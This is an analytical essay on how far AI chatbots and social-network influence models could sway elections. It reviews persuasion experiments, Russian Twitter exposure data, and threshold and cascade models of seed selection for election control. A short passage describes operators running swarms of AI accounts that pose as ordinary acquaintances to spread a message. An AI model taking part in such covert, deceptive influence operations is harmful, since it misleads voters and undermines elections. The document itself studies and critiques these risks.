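Kalla and Broockman attribute the small effects in general elections partly to party loyalty. Americans' views on issues now match their party's more closely than they used to, so few voters hold an opinion that would lead them to vote for the other party. Thinking harder about the issues gives everyone else another reason to vote as they always have. An AI could persuade such a voter about the minimum wage without changing their vote.

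A chatbot might do better with the few voters who disagree with their own party on an important issue. Before Oregon's 2008 Senate election, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters and wrote only to those who shared its position, many of whom were mistaken about the Republican senator's record. The letters changed the vote by 3.9 percentage points. Kalla and Broockman regard this as a rare case, because most people don't answer surveys and campaigns can't easily guess who holds such views. A chatbot can find these disagreements by asking about them during the conversation.

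Party loyalty also can't be the whole explanation everywhere. Canada has party labels too, yet chatbots there changed stated votes by about five to seven points. Either partisanship limits persuasion less outside the United States, or conversations with a current model can persuade partisans when doorstep visits did not.

Of the barriers to persuading voters, AI seems best able to overcome their familiarity with the candidates. Kalla and Broockman argue that by election day, people have come across most of the relevant facts in the news and remembered the ones they care about, so a campaign that repeats those facts adds nothing. But current models persuade mainly by supplying information, and they can bring up details that a voter has never heard. This ability should help least in contests between famous candidates. Consistent with that, the average effect in Hewitt and colleagues' archive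 was smallest in the presidential race, although the gap between 2018 and 2020 suggests that the year also matters.

Kalla and Broockman conclude from randomised experiments that one more campaign contact has almost no effect. Opposing campaigns are a separate obstacle, and the two sides cancelling out can't explain this result. The opponent doesn't know which voters are in the treatment group, so it can't answer the message only there. If the message worked, the treatment group would still move relative to the control group.

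Rival campaigns' chatbots can cancel out much of each other's effect on an election result. At the US estimate, a campaign whose chatbot holds 100,000 conversations gains about 2,600 votes on its rival. If the rival's equally good chatbot holds 80,000 conversations with other voters, the net gain falls to about 520. A better model doesn't help once both sides have it, so the advantage would go to whichever campaign gets it first or can afford to use it more. Hewitt and colleagues similarly argue that testing advertisements benefits well-funded campaigns most, because they can show the winning version to more people.

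Competing messages may also weaken each other. Kalla and Broockman cite experiments in which hearing both sides of a debate reduced or eliminated the effect of one side's framing. An AI might keep more of its effect than a slogan would, because it can answer the other side's argument. But voters could take that answer to the other side's chatbot and get a rebuttal.

Being persuasive helps least with the remaining obstacle, which is getting people's attention. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect most people to keep consuming little political news even when AI is widely used, and lasting changes in public opinion to remain hard to achieve on a large scale. They think AI will matter more by making propaganda and surveillance easier for groups that previously lacked the capacity.

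Getting voters' attention isn't enough to persuade them either. Working America's canvassers talked to voters in person, and its experiments counted only people who had answered the door. Near the election, the canvassing still didn't persuade those people.

### Exposure and persuasiveness

The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025) argues that the impact of a piece of content depends on both how many people see it and how much it affects each of them, but that exposure varies far more. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely even tens of times as persuasive as average ones.

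If 1,000 people see a typical post and it persuades 1% of them, it persuades ten people. Making the post three times as persuasive would raise that to 30, while showing the original to 100,000 people would raise it to 1,000. Someone who wants to change many minds should therefore focus on distribution first, and so should anyone trying to work out which content does the most harm.

Differences in reach can be far larger than differences in persuasiveness. The advertisements that Hewitt and colleagues studied differed in persuasiveness by about half the average effect. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, examined accounts that the agency ran before the 2016 US election. They found that 1% of those accounts produced 89% of the Russian posts in their participants' feeds. On average, an account in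 that top 1% appeared about 800 times as often as one of the rest, a far larger gap than any known difference in persuasiveness.

The argument applies most directly to AI-written posts and advertisements. A campaign gains very little from using a model to write a thousand more posts that hardly anyone sees. The argument is harder to apply to chatbots, because the same product both holds people's attention and tries to persuade them. A popular assistant already has an audience that a campaign's own bot would struggle to attract. By the essay's logic, a slight lean in that assistant's answers could matter more than an extremely persuasive bot with a few thousand users.

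### The Russian accounts of 2016

Large exposure figures can also mislead. Facebook estimated that Russian content reached as many as 126 million Americans, but Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) note in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* that this content made up about 0.004% of what Americans saw in the Facebook news feed. They found that false and extreme material is generally a small part of what people see online, and that a minority who already hold strong views see most of it.

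Eady and colleagues surveyed 1,496 Americans in April 2016 and again shortly before the election, obtained their reported votes afterwards, and collected the posts that had appeared in their Twitter feeds. One percent of participants accounted for 70% of exposures to the Russian accounts, and 10% accounted for 98%. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many of these posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average participant's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, against 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

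People with more Russian posts in their feeds were no more likely to move towards Trump. Eady and colleagues estimated that exposure changed the vote by −0.18 percentage points, slightly against him, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to +0.78. They also found no meaningful relationship between exposure and policy opinions or polarisation.

If the true effect was at the top of that range, 0.78% of Twitter users switched from Hillary Clinton to Trump. About 21% of American adults used Twitter, so those who switched would be roughly 0.16% of all adults, and they would have changed the margin by about a third of a percentage point. Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points. If Twitter users there were typical, even an effect that large would not have cost him the state, and Clinton would have needed other states as well to win the election.

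This calculation treats the relationship as causal, which Eady and colleagues warn against because exposure wasn't randomly assigned. The estimate also depends mainly on the small group who saw most of the posts, largely committed Republicans whom the posts could hardly have converted. It is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if similar posts reached undecided voters. It also doesn't cover Facebook, the hacking of Democratic emails or the effect of public alarm about Russian interference.

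Kim and colleagues also object that studies like this one assume that people saw a post if it appeared in their feed or came from an account they followed, and people choose whom to follow. They instead used software that recorded the Facebook advertisements people received in the six weeks before the same election, and matched those people to official turnout records. After adjusting for 35 characteristics, they found that turnout was about 1.9 points lower among people who had received advertisements meant to discourage voting.

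Their measure of exposure is better, but it doesn't show what caused the difference. Advertisers chose whom to target, and they may have picked people who were already less likely to vote, for reasons the 35 characteristics don't capture. The study also included advertisements from undisclosed sponsors of all kinds, not only Russian ones. The study is a reason not to extend the Twitter result to targeted advertising or turnout, but it doesn't show that Eady and colleagues were wrong about vote choice.

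A language model could have written more convincing posts for the Internet Research Agency, but most would still have reached people who already supported Trump. To have a larger effect, an AI-run network of accounts would have to get into the feeds of voters who were not looking for that kind of content.

### Close races and little-known contests

People who expect more from AI reply that this record consists of brief, one-way messages rather than conversations. This is a fair objection about advertisements and texts, but even the largest gain that Hackenburg and colleagues found from conversation, about 50%, would raise an advertisement's effect only from 0.8 points to 1.2.

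The reply applies less well to canvassing. Working America's canvassers asked about voters' concerns and responded to them, much as Lin and colleagues' chatbots did, and found it just as hard to win votes near an election. But the canvassers relied on a script and their own memory, while a chatbot can produce dozens of relevant facts in a few minutes. Only a field experiment with an AI canvasser could establish whether that difference is enough to change votes in the last weeks of an American general election.

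Conversation does not always persuade people more than a single message does. PsyPost (2026) reported on experiments in which personalised messages and interactive AI chats changed attitudes no more than one generic message did. Motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that draws out a person's own reasons for change, was often the least effective method. These findings may conflict less with those of Hackenburg and colleagues than they seem to, because that team also got poor results from a listening technique and got its best results from information. Conversation seems to make a chatbot more persuasive mainly when the chatbot uses the extra time to present evidence.

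The other reply accepts that the effects are small but holds that they can still matter. Coppock told Yale, in *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020), that effects of the size his team found "could make the difference between winning and losing a close election". With an effect of 0.25 percentage points, a campaign that texts 40,000 of its supporters gains about 100 votes, enough to win a district it would otherwise lose by 80. But few districts are that close, the campaign can't be sure in advance which ones will be, and the opponent can send texts too.

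The sceptics' own evidence suggests that persuasion can have larger effects in little-known contests. In North Carolina in 2016, Working America's canvassers talked to voters about the races for president and Senate, then left leaflets about two other contests. The conversations had no detectable effect on either race. But the leaflet raised support for the endorsed candidate in a nonpartisan state Supreme Court race, which got little news coverage, by about 9 points, with a confidence interval from roughly 1 to 17. Some voters may have had the leaflet in front of them when they answered the survey, so the true effect at the ballot box was probably smaller. Even so, the leaflet did better in the court race than the conversations did in the presidential race.

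## The case that social networks could multiply a small push

The last factor in the rough estimate for a whole campaign is how far its influence spreads from the people it persuades to their friends. Computer scientists have studied this spread with mathematical models in which influence travels along links between voters. In one model, a campaign that reaches five voters out of nearly 2,000 can change more than 200 votes or only about 20, depending on a number that nobody has measured.

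### The linear threshold model

Most of this work builds on *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2003), which is about a marketing problem. A company has to choose a few people to give free samples to, hoping that their friends, and then their friends' friends, will buy the product.

In the linear threshold model, every person is either active or inactive. For an election, an active person can represent someone who has taken up the campaign's message and passes it on. Each link has a weight between 0 and 1 that measures how much one person influences another, and the weights of the links into any one person add up to at most 1. Each person also has a threshold between 0 and 1, and a high threshold means the person is resistant to influence.

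The campaign activates the seeds at the start. In each round, a person becomes active if the combined weight of their active contacts reaches that person's threshold. Active people stay active, and the process stops when a round adds no one.

Suppose a voter has a threshold of 0.5 and three contacts, with weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. If only the first contact is active, the total active weight is 0.3 and the voter stays inactive. If the second becomes active too, the total reaches 0.6, so the voter becomes active in the next round and starts to influence others.

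Nobody knows real people's thresholds, so Kempe and colleagues draw each one at random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and average the results over many draws. A voter's chance of becoming active therefore equals the combined weight of their active contacts. If that weight is 0.6, 60% of the possible thresholds are low enough for the voter to become active.

### Why each extra seed adds less

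Random thresholds also mean that an extra seed adds less, on average, the more seeds there already are. Mathematicians call this property submodularity.

The reason is easiest to see with a single voter. If the voter's threshold is known to be exactly 0.5 and two contacts each have a weight of 0.3, the voter becomes active only once both contacts are. Two seeds can therefore have far more than twice the effect of one. If the threshold is random, the second contact adds no more than the first, because the first raises the voter's chance of becoming active from 0 to 0.3 and the second raises it from 0.3 to 0.6.

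In a whole network, seeds also overlap in whom they reach. Kempe and colleagues show this by replacing the thresholds with a lottery that gives the same results. Each person picks at most one contact to listen to, and the chance of picking a given contact equals that contact's weight. A person becomes active if following the picks from one contact to the next leads to a seed. Once everyone has picked, the group each seed reaches is fixed. A new seed adds only the people in its group whom other seeds don't already reach, and fewer of them remain as the number of seeds grows. This is true for every outcome of the lottery, so it is also true on average.

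*On the Submodularity of Influence in Social Networks* proves a more general result, conjectured by Kempe and colleagues, that the whole network has diminishing returns as long as each person responds to additional active contacts with diminishing or constant returns. People who hold out until several friends agree, and then give way, don't meet that condition. *Influence Spread in Social Networks* (2014) considers other distributions of thresholds, one of which makes influence spread exactly as a disease does in a standard epidemic model.

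Diminishing returns make good seeds easy to find with a "greedy" method, which picks the person who would add the most to the spread, then the person who would add the most given the first pick, and so on. Checking every possible set is impractical because there are about 200 trillion ways to choose five people from 1,899. The problem is NP-hard, a class for which computer scientists know no fast exact method and generally believe that none exists.

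Kempe and colleagues prove that the greedy method achieves at least 63% of the best possible result (1 − 1/e, where e is about 2.718). Suppose the best five seeds would activate 100 people. Because of diminishing returns, at least one of those five would activate 20 or more alone, so the greedy method's first pick activates at least 20. If that pick activates only 20, adding the best five would activate at least 80 more, so the second pick adds at least 16. After five picks, the total is at least 67. With more seeds, the guaranteed share falls, but never below 63%.

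They also tried the method on a network of 10,748 physicists linked by co-authored papers. It activated about 18% more people than choosing the physicists with the most links, many of whom shared the same contacts.

### From an active voter to a changed ranking

A voter has a ranking of the candidates, which "active" and "inactive" can't describe. Corò and colleagues therefore add a second step, and call the result Linear Threshold Ranking (LTR). The message first spreads as in the original model. When it has stopped, each voter moves the target candidate up the list by this number of places:

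```
places risen = min( r − 1, floor( (α / t) × W ) )
```

Here r is the target's current rank on the voter's list (1 is first place), t is the voter's threshold, and W is the total weight of the voter's active contacts. The number α (alpha), from 0 to 1, sets how easily the target moves. It can vary by rank, so the last step into first place can be harder than a step up from the bottom. "Floor" means rounding down to a whole number, and the "min" stops the target from rising past first place. Each candidate the target overtakes drops one place. The same rule works in reverse for campaigns that try to push the target down.

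Suppose a voter ranks the target third and the voter's active contacts have a combined weight of 0.6. If α is 1, the target rises by 0.6 divided by the voter's threshold, rounded down. The target therefore rises two places, to first, if the threshold is 0.3 or lower, one place if it is above 0.3 but no higher than 0.6, and not at all if it is above 0.6. If α is 0.1, these limits fall to 0.03 and 0.06.

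| α | Chance of rising two places | Chance of rising one place | Chance of no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.94 |

The chance that this voter becomes active is 0.6 in both cases, because α does not affect how the message spreads. At α = 0.1, nine out of ten people who become active pass the message on without changing their own ranking. This assumption favors the campaign, since people who were not persuaded may have little reason to spread its message, or may spread it while mocking it.

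The voting rule matters as well. Under plurality rule, only a move to first place counts, and a voter who ranks the target at r makes that move with probability α × W / (r − 1). A voter who ranks the target tenth is therefore one-ninth as likely to end up voting for it as a voter with the same contacts who ranks it second. The Borda count also rewards smaller moves. With α = 1, the voter in the example gives the target 0.9 extra Borda points on average, but has only a 0.3 chance of moving it to first place.

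### What the guarantees cover

Corò and colleagues prove that the target's expected score still has diminishing returns under LTR for plurality rule, the Borda count and any other rule that awards points by rank. The greedy method therefore achieves at least 63% of the largest possible gain in the target's score.

The guarantee for the margin is a third of that, (1/3)(1 − 1/e), or about 21%. The margin depends both on how many votes the target gains and on which rival loses them. The greedy method counts only the target's gains, so it may pick seeds who mostly win over supporters of minor candidates, whose switches change the margin less. When the aim is to hurt a candidate instead, the corresponding guarantee is (1/2)(1 − 1/e), or about 32%.

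These percentages are shares of the best result that the same number of seeds could achieve in the model. If the best seeds would change the margin by 120 votes, the greedy method is sure to change it by at least 25. A target who starts 100 votes behind would win by 20 with the best seeds, but might still lose by 75 with the greedy ones. If the best seeds could change the margin by only four votes, the guaranteed change is less than one vote.

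Corò and colleagues prove that somebody who knew every link, every weight and every voter's ranking could choose effective seeds with a manageable amount of computing. The number of votes that would change depends on the weights and on α, and the proofs hold whether these are large or tiny. The proofs alone therefore don't support a conclusion as strong as theirs, that social influence is a "salient threat to election integrity".

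### Influence through one contact at a time

Two years earlier, *Controlling Elections through Social Influence* (Wilder and Vorobeychik, 2017) had begun this line of research with a different model of spread. In its independent cascade model, each newly influenced voter gets one chance to influence each contact, and succeeds with a fixed probability. Contacts act separately, so one can be enough to influence a voter. The model has no α, and every influenced voter moves the target up exactly one place unless it is already first. The election uses plurality rule, which counts only first choices, so the target can gain votes only from voters who already rank it second.

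In cascade models, a modest increase in the assumed strength of influence can make a cascade spread much further. Kempe and colleagues ran cascades on their network of physicists. When each joint paper gave one physicist a 1% chance of influencing the other, each seed activated about three more people on average. When the chance was 10%, a single well-chosen seed activated almost a quarter of the network.

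Wilder and Vorobeychik prove the same guarantees for the margin that Corò and colleagues later proved for LTR. They also study the target's probability of winning, which matters more to most campaigns. They show that no fast method can guarantee any fixed share of the best possible probability unless NP-hard problems have fast solutions. This is because winning is all or nothing. If a target needs 50 more voters, the first 49 don't raise its chance of winning and the fiftieth makes the win certain, so a method that adds one seed at a time can't use that chance to choose the early seeds.

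The researchers compared their methods with a slower one that searches for the best seeds directly, using four networks of about 1,200 to 2,900 voters with randomly assigned preferences. With 25 to 100 seeds, the greedy method achieved at least 73% of the best change in margin, far above the guaranteed 21%. With only two candidates, it achieved nearly 100%, compared with a guaranteed 63%.

The tests on the probability of winning used 50 seeds and five candidates. On average, the method reached 40% to 60% of the best probability, depending on the network. It did well when the target candidate started close behind. But in some races that the target could only just win with the best seeds, it chose seeds that gave the target a 0.1% chance of winning when others would have given a 99% chance. Fifty seeds is also a lot for networks this small. In the two smallest, it is 3% to 4% of voters, which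 would be more than 300,000 people in an electorate of ten million.

*Multi-Winner Election Control via Social Influence* (Abouei Mehrizi and D'Angelo, 2020) considers an even harder version of the problem, in which a campaign wants its party to win as many seats in a parliament as possible. No fast method can guarantee any fixed share of the best result there either. A guarantee becomes possible again if people vote for parties instead of individual candidates.

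*Election Manipulation on Social Networks* (2019) concludes, contrary to Corò and colleagues, that effective manipulation is unlikely, and calls this good news for democracy. In its model, choosing seeds is hard even when the voters form a simple line, and the best-known greedy methods have no guarantee of performing well. Choosing which links to add or remove is hard even for a manipulator with an unlimited budget.

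The mathematics doesn't support that reassurance either. A hardness result means that every fast method fails on some networks, but those networks may never occur in practice. The greedy method came close to the best margin on all four of Wilder and Vorobeychik's networks, and a campaign needs only good enough seeds, not the best ones. If elections are safe from this kind of campaign, it is more likely because people influence one another's votes too little than because the seeds are hard to compute.

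### When the campaign doesn't know how people will vote

All the models so far assume the campaign knows every voter's ranking. *Election Control through Social Influence with Unknown Preferences* (Abouei Mehrizi, Cruciani and colleagues, 2019) drops that assumption. Its campaign knows only how likely each voter is to choose each candidate, which it might estimate from the political posts the voter has liked or shared.

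The message spreads by the linear threshold rule. When a voter becomes active, their probability of choosing the target candidate rises from p to (p + W) / (1 + W), where W is the combined weight of their active contacts. The other candidates' probabilities shrink in proportion. For example, if W is 0.6, a voter's 20% chance of choosing the target rises to 50%.

That is a very large effect. A conversation with one of Lin and colleagues' US chatbots added one or two percentage points, and W would have to be about 0.02 to match that for the same voter.

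In this model, however, no fast method can guarantee any fixed share of the best possible change in margin, provided certain conjectures about the limits of computation are true. Abouei Mehrizi and colleagues prove this with networks in which every link is so weak that the message almost never gets past the seeds. In effect, only the seeds' own votes can change, and a seed's vote changes only if some of its contacts are also seeds. The campaign therefore has to find the group of a given size with the most links among its members, which is a notoriously hard problem. All the voters in these networks are certain to choose the same rival at the start, so the difficulty comes from the rule for changing votes, not from any ignorance on the campaign's part.

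The greedy method regains a guarantee if the rule is relaxed slightly, so that anyone with an active contact becomes somewhat more likely to choose the target, even if they never become active themselves. It then achieves at least (1/6)(1 − 1/e), or about 11%, of the best possible change in margin. Abouei Mehrizi and colleagues also report that the hardness of the stricter version looked "purely theoretical" in early experiments.

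But the two versions lead to different winners. In a network of 1,224 blogs about US politics, each labelled liberal or conservative, the liberal candidate started behind and won with five seeds under the relaxed rule, but did not win even with ten under the strict one. In a network of 105 political books, linked when the same customers bought them, the liberal candidate overtook the conservative with one seed under the relaxed rule and needed five under the strict one. The result therefore depends on a question about human behaviour, which is whether slightly influenced people shift their votes slightly or not at all.

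### The simulated elections

Corò and colleagues tested LTR on the same four networks as Wilder and Vorobeychik. One consists of Facebook users, one of students at the University of California, Irvine who had exchanged instant messages, one of researchers who had written papers together, and one of US political blogs. They tried elections with two, five and ten candidates, budgets of 5, 10 and 15 seeds, and α values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1. For each combination, they gave the voters random rankings ten times and simulated the spread 20 times for each set of rankings, which made 43,200 runs in all.

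With ten candidates, five seeds and plurality rule, the target won this often:

| Network | Voters | α = 1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook users | 2,888 | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Irvine students | 1,899 | 100% | 98% | 40% |
| Researchers | 1,461 | 51% | 31% | 18% |
| Political blogs | 1,224 | 100% | 97% | 41% |

If ten candidates had random support, each would win about 10% of the time without a campaign. Five seeds among more than a thousand voters seem extremely powerful when α is 0.5 or more. At α = 0.1, they are much weaker in every network except Facebook, and adding seeds doesn't make up for it. Tripling the number of seeds to 15 raised the win rate from 40% to 62% among the Irvine students and from 18% to 24% among the researchers.

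A lower α means less movement in both the paper's formula and its results, but one sentence in the discussion of these results mistakenly implies that a lower α makes the target move faster.

The researchers' network resisted best because it consists of 267 clusters with no links between them. Five seeds can therefore reach at most five clusters, whatever α is.

The Facebook network, at the other extreme, was easy to influence because its makers collected data only on ten users and the people linked to them. It has 2,981 links for 2,888 people, barely more than one each, so most people's only contact is one of the ten. A campaign with ten seeds can make all ten central users active, and nearly everyone else then has an active contact, so it makes sense that going from ten seeds to 15 hardly changed anything.

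The size of the effect on that network also follows from the assumptions. Corò and colleagues had no data on influence, so they gave the links random weights. If those weights average about a half, then with α = 1 about half of the people who can hear from a central user should change their vote. The simulated result is close to that. With two candidates, roughly 1,440 of the 2,888 voters started out against the target, and a final margin of about 1,470 votes means that around 735 of them, or 51%, switched.

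Real Facebook users have many contacts in common and would hear from people on both sides. The easy victories on this network and the weak results among the researchers are poor guides to a typical electorate. The student and blog networks, which have many more links per person, are better guides.

### How close the simulated races were

Random rankings also make the race begin near a tie, because each voter is equally likely to prefer either of two candidates, just as a long series of coin tosses comes out close to half heads. Among the 1,899 Irvine students, the starting margin has a standard deviation of about 44 votes, so in about two thirds of such races the gap is less than 2.3% of the electorate.

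With two candidates, five seeds and α = 0.1, the target won 95% of the time, by 67 votes on average. The races began within 44 votes of a tie, so a push of a few dozen votes would be enough to win most of them.

Part of the 67-vote margin was probably there from the start. According to the LTR formula, the expected gain with two candidates is proportional to α, so we can estimate the starting lead from the results. Among the students, the average final margin with five seeds was 67 votes at α = 0.1, 230 at α = 0.5 and 442 at α = 1. These figures fit a starting lead of a little over 20 votes plus a gain of about 42 votes for each 0.1 of α. With only ten random sets of rankings, an average starting lead of 20 votes could easily arise by chance.

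The target has a similar head start in the other networks. In the network of researchers, where the final margins were 30, 55 and 86 votes, the five seeds seem to have added only about six votes at α = 0.1. The target won 74% of those races, more because of its early lead than because of the campaign.

For the students, a gain of 42 votes in the margin means that about 21 people switched, or roughly four for each seed. If a real campaign could win four votes for each person it reached, the spread factor would matter more than almost anything else in the calculation. But 42 votes is only 2.2% of the electorate. A target who began ten points behind, 45% to 55%, would need to gain 190 votes. At α = 0.1 the target would still lose by nearly 150, while at α = 0.5 the target could narrowly win.

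Random rankings of ten candidates give each about a tenth of the first places, around 190 among the students, so a few dozen extra votes can take a candidate from the middle of the field to victory. Corò and colleagues describe these ten-candidate elections as the hardest test, but in a real one, two or three candidates usually have most of the support. Moving a minor candidate past them would take hundreds of votes in a network of this size.

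The starting positions also explain many of the results on the researchers' network. At α = 0.5 with ten candidates, the target won 31% of runs overall, but its win rate varied between the ten sets of random rankings by about as much as it could. The target must have won nearly every run with about three of the sets and lost nearly every run with the others, so the rankings determined the outcome of most of those elections before the message began to spread.

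### The assumed strength of influence

With two candidates, a voter who prefers the rival switches with probability α × W, where W is the combined weight of the voter's active contacts and can't be more than 1. So α is the share of the rival's supporters who would switch if all their contacts were active and had the maximum combined weight. All of them would switch at α = 1, half at α = 0.5, and one in ten at α = 0.1.

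No experiment has measured this, but the chatbot studies suggest its rough size. If about half of Lin and colleagues' US participants did not support Harris beforehand, the pro-Harris chatbot's gain of 2.1 percentage points means it won over a net 4% or so of those non-supporters. In Canada, the chatbots won over roughly 10%. Friends may well be more persuasive than a chatbot, especially if many of them agree. Even so, α values of 0.5 and 1 look far too high for a presidential race between well-known candidates, and the results at α = 0.1 are the better guide. A higher value might be realistic for a little-known contest.

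The random weights are just as uncertain. Corò and colleagues acknowledge that real weights and preferences aren't available, but think a campaign could estimate them, and point to other research in which greedy methods coped well with errors. Their own simulations didn't test the effect of errors, because the method chose seeds using the exact weights and rankings that then determined the outcome. A campaign with poor estimates might choose people nobody listens to.

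In these simulations, voters' rankings were also unrelated to their contacts' rankings, whereas real acquaintances tend to have similar politics. The blogs in the fourth network, for instance, mostly link to others on their own side. A message for the target candidate would therefore travel mostly among people who already support that candidate. But a seed in an undecided group might have more effect than the simulations suggest, because the whole group could be open to the message. Abouei Mehrizi and colleagues were more realistic in basing each blog's preference on the labels of the blogs it was linked to. In their stricter model, this was the network on which ten seeds couldn't make the liberal candidate win.

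LTR also assumes, optimistically, that the people a campaign selects as seeds always become active. If only one person in 50 agreed to pass on a chatbot's argument, a campaign would have to approach about 250 people to get five seeds, and it couldn't choose which five. Kempe and colleagues extended their marketing model to cover people who respond only some of the time. A similar guarantee still holds, but a campaign has to spend more to achieve the same spread.

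An operator with a swarm of AI accounts might not need to recruit anyone. Accounts posing as ordinary acquaintances would count as active contacts, and would add directly to W if voters gave them any weight. They could repeat the message for as long as the operator wanted. The models take as given how much weight people give to online acquaintances they have never met.

Finally, these campaigns have no opposition. Only one side chooses seeds and spreads a message, and voters who have moved the target up never move it down again. If the rival can find good seeds with the same method, its message will spread through the same network, and many voters will have active contacts on both sides. The gain of 42 votes from five seeds among the Irvine students assumes that the other candidate does nothing.

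## Whether political opinions spread as the models assume

The guarantees for choosing seeds apply to the average spread over many random draws of voters' thresholds. An election happens only once, with the thresholds voters actually have, and the spread could be far from that average if some draws produce cascades that reach almost everyone and others produce cascades that stop at once.

### One missing rioter

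In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter used fixed thresholds. He imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start, all able to see one another. A person's threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which leads the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough to bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 join.

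Suppose the person with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead. The first rioter still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be the second. The two crowds are almost identical, yet a newspaper would probably report the first as a mob of radicals and the second as a lone troublemaker among respectable citizens.

Granovetter's general rule is that the share of people who have joined by the next round equals the share whose thresholds are no higher than the present level:

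```
share joined next round = share of people with threshold ≤ share joined now
```

The process stops when the two sides are equal. In the second crowd, that happens at one person.

Fixed thresholds also break the pattern of diminishing returns. If somebody persuaded any one of the 99 bystanders in the second crowd to join, there would be two rioters. The people with a threshold of 2 would then join and the rest would follow, so one seed would add 99 people. The guarantees that Corò and colleagues proved don't apply to a crowd like this.

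Granovetter lists voting among the uses of the model. People may wait for others to support a candidate, partly because of social influence and partly because they don't want to waste their vote. If many voters like a minor candidate best but each wants to see some support first, the candidate could gain wide support in one electorate and little in another with nearly the same opinions.

Real people don't follow thresholds as strictly as these models assume, and the difference matters a great deal. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) gave each simulated person a small chance of joining too early, holding back or dropping out, with an average error rate of about 3%. They drew groups of 100 from a population with an average threshold of 25, choosing the spread of thresholds that makes the result hardest to predict. When thresholds were fixed, about a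 quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest stalled. With small errors added, practically every group reached full participation within 25 rounds.

The errors make outcomes more predictable because somebody usually acts early enough to fill a gap in the chain, and larger groups have more chances for this to happen. Groups of 1,000 needed only ten rounds, while groups of ten remained almost as unpredictable as before. A national election is therefore unlikely to depend on one person's threshold, though the outcome in a small circle of friends might. But errors can also start a cascade in a group where nobody was willing to go first, so they don't make every outcome predictable.

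### When one contact is enough

Rioters in Granovetter's model can see the whole crowd, but voters hear from a limited number of people. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, worked out when one person's change can set off a chain reaction in a large network where each person changes once a certain share of their contacts has changed.

Watts calls a person vulnerable if one active contact is enough. Someone with a threshold of 18% is vulnerable with five contacts, because one out of five is 20%, but not with six, because one out of six is only 17%. Very large cascades can start from a single person if

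```
sum over all k of  k × (k − 1) × v(k) × p(k)  >  z
```

Here p(k) is the share of people with k contacts, v(k) is the chance that such a person is vulnerable, and z is the average number of contacts. Dividing the left side by z gives the average number of new links the message can take after it travels along a random link, counting only links from vulnerable people. The message can keep spreading, much as an epidemic does, if that number is above one, and it dies out if the number is below one.

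If everyone has four contacts and a threshold of 18%, everyone is vulnerable and can pass the message to three more people, so a large cascade is possible. With ten contacts each and the same threshold, nobody is vulnerable, so the message doesn't spread from a single seed.

More contacts can therefore make large cascades less likely. When Watts simulated random networks with this threshold, large cascades occurred only if people averaged roughly one to six contacts. Networks with fewer contacts were too fragmented for a change to spread far, while in those with more, the contacts who hadn't changed outweighed the one who had.

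Near the upper limit, Watts found networks that were "robust yet fragile". In one set of 1,000 trials, a single cascade spread through nearly the whole network, and all the others died out quickly. Nothing distinguished the successful seed in advance. In an electorate like that, hundreds of influence campaigns could fail and the next could still succeed, so a record of failed campaigns would be weak evidence of safety.

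A network is more fragile when people's thresholds vary, because some of those who change easily also have many contacts. Variation in the number of contacts makes it less fragile, because the people whom one contact can tip are then often those with few contacts, who can't pass the message on to many others.

Whether real voters meet Watts's condition depends on whose opinions they take into account. The Facebook users in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) had 149 friends on average, about ten of them close. If all 149 counted equally, one friend would be enough to change a user's opinion only if that user's threshold was below 0.7%. If only the ten close friends counted, a threshold of 10% would be low enough. In this model, an electorate is fragile when people take their cues from a few others and change their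 minds easily. That seems more plausible in a little-known local contest than in a presidential race.

The condition applies only when the initial adopters are very few and scattered across a large network. A campaign that wins over several of a voter's contacts can persuade that voter even if one contact never would.

### Clusters and the bridges between them

*Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) focuses on the need for several contacts. A simple contagion, such as a cold or a football score, can spread through one contact, but a complex contagion needs two or more separate sources. Hearing from the same friend five times counts as only one source.

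Centola and Macy give four reasons why someone might adopt a behaviour only after several others have. Joining may be worthwhile only if enough others do, as with a vote for a minor candidate. A surprising claim is more credible when it comes from several people. An unpopular choice feels more legitimate once friends have made it. And excitement builds in a crowd. The first three reasons could apply to switching candidates.

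The number of contacts it takes to persuade someone affects which links help an opinion spread. In a circle where each person is linked to the two nearest people on either side, an opinion that starts with two neighbours can travel all the way round even if everyone needs two contacts who already hold it, because the next person always knows the last two to adopt it. A single link across the circle would speed up a rumour, which needs only one contact to spread, but it wouldn't carry the opinion across, because the person at the far end would have only one contact who holds it.

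If a person becomes active only after two of their contacts have, a contagion needs a bridge of three links to start spreading in another part of the network. Two of the links activate one person there. The third connects an active person to that person's neighbour, who then has two active contacts as well. In general, a contagion that needs *a* contacts requires a bridge of *a* × (*a* + 1) / 2 links, which is six for three contacts and ten for four.

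Centola and Macy also simulated a grid of 40,000 people with eight neighbours each, replacing local links with random ones. A few random links greatly sped up a simple contagion but did nothing for a complex one. A moderate number could help a complex contagion spread if people needed only a few contacts who had already adopted. Beyond a critical number, complex contagions suddenly began to fail almost every time, because too many people's friends no longer knew one another.

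Polarised clusters can help a message spread within one political camp and also keep it from spreading to the other. Suppose two camps have 1,000 members each, and each person knows exactly one member of the other camp, which makes 1,000 links between the camps. If people adopt a message only after two of their contacts have, a message that has convinced the whole first camp still can't convince anyone in the second. A rumour that people pass on after hearing it from one contact would cross at once.

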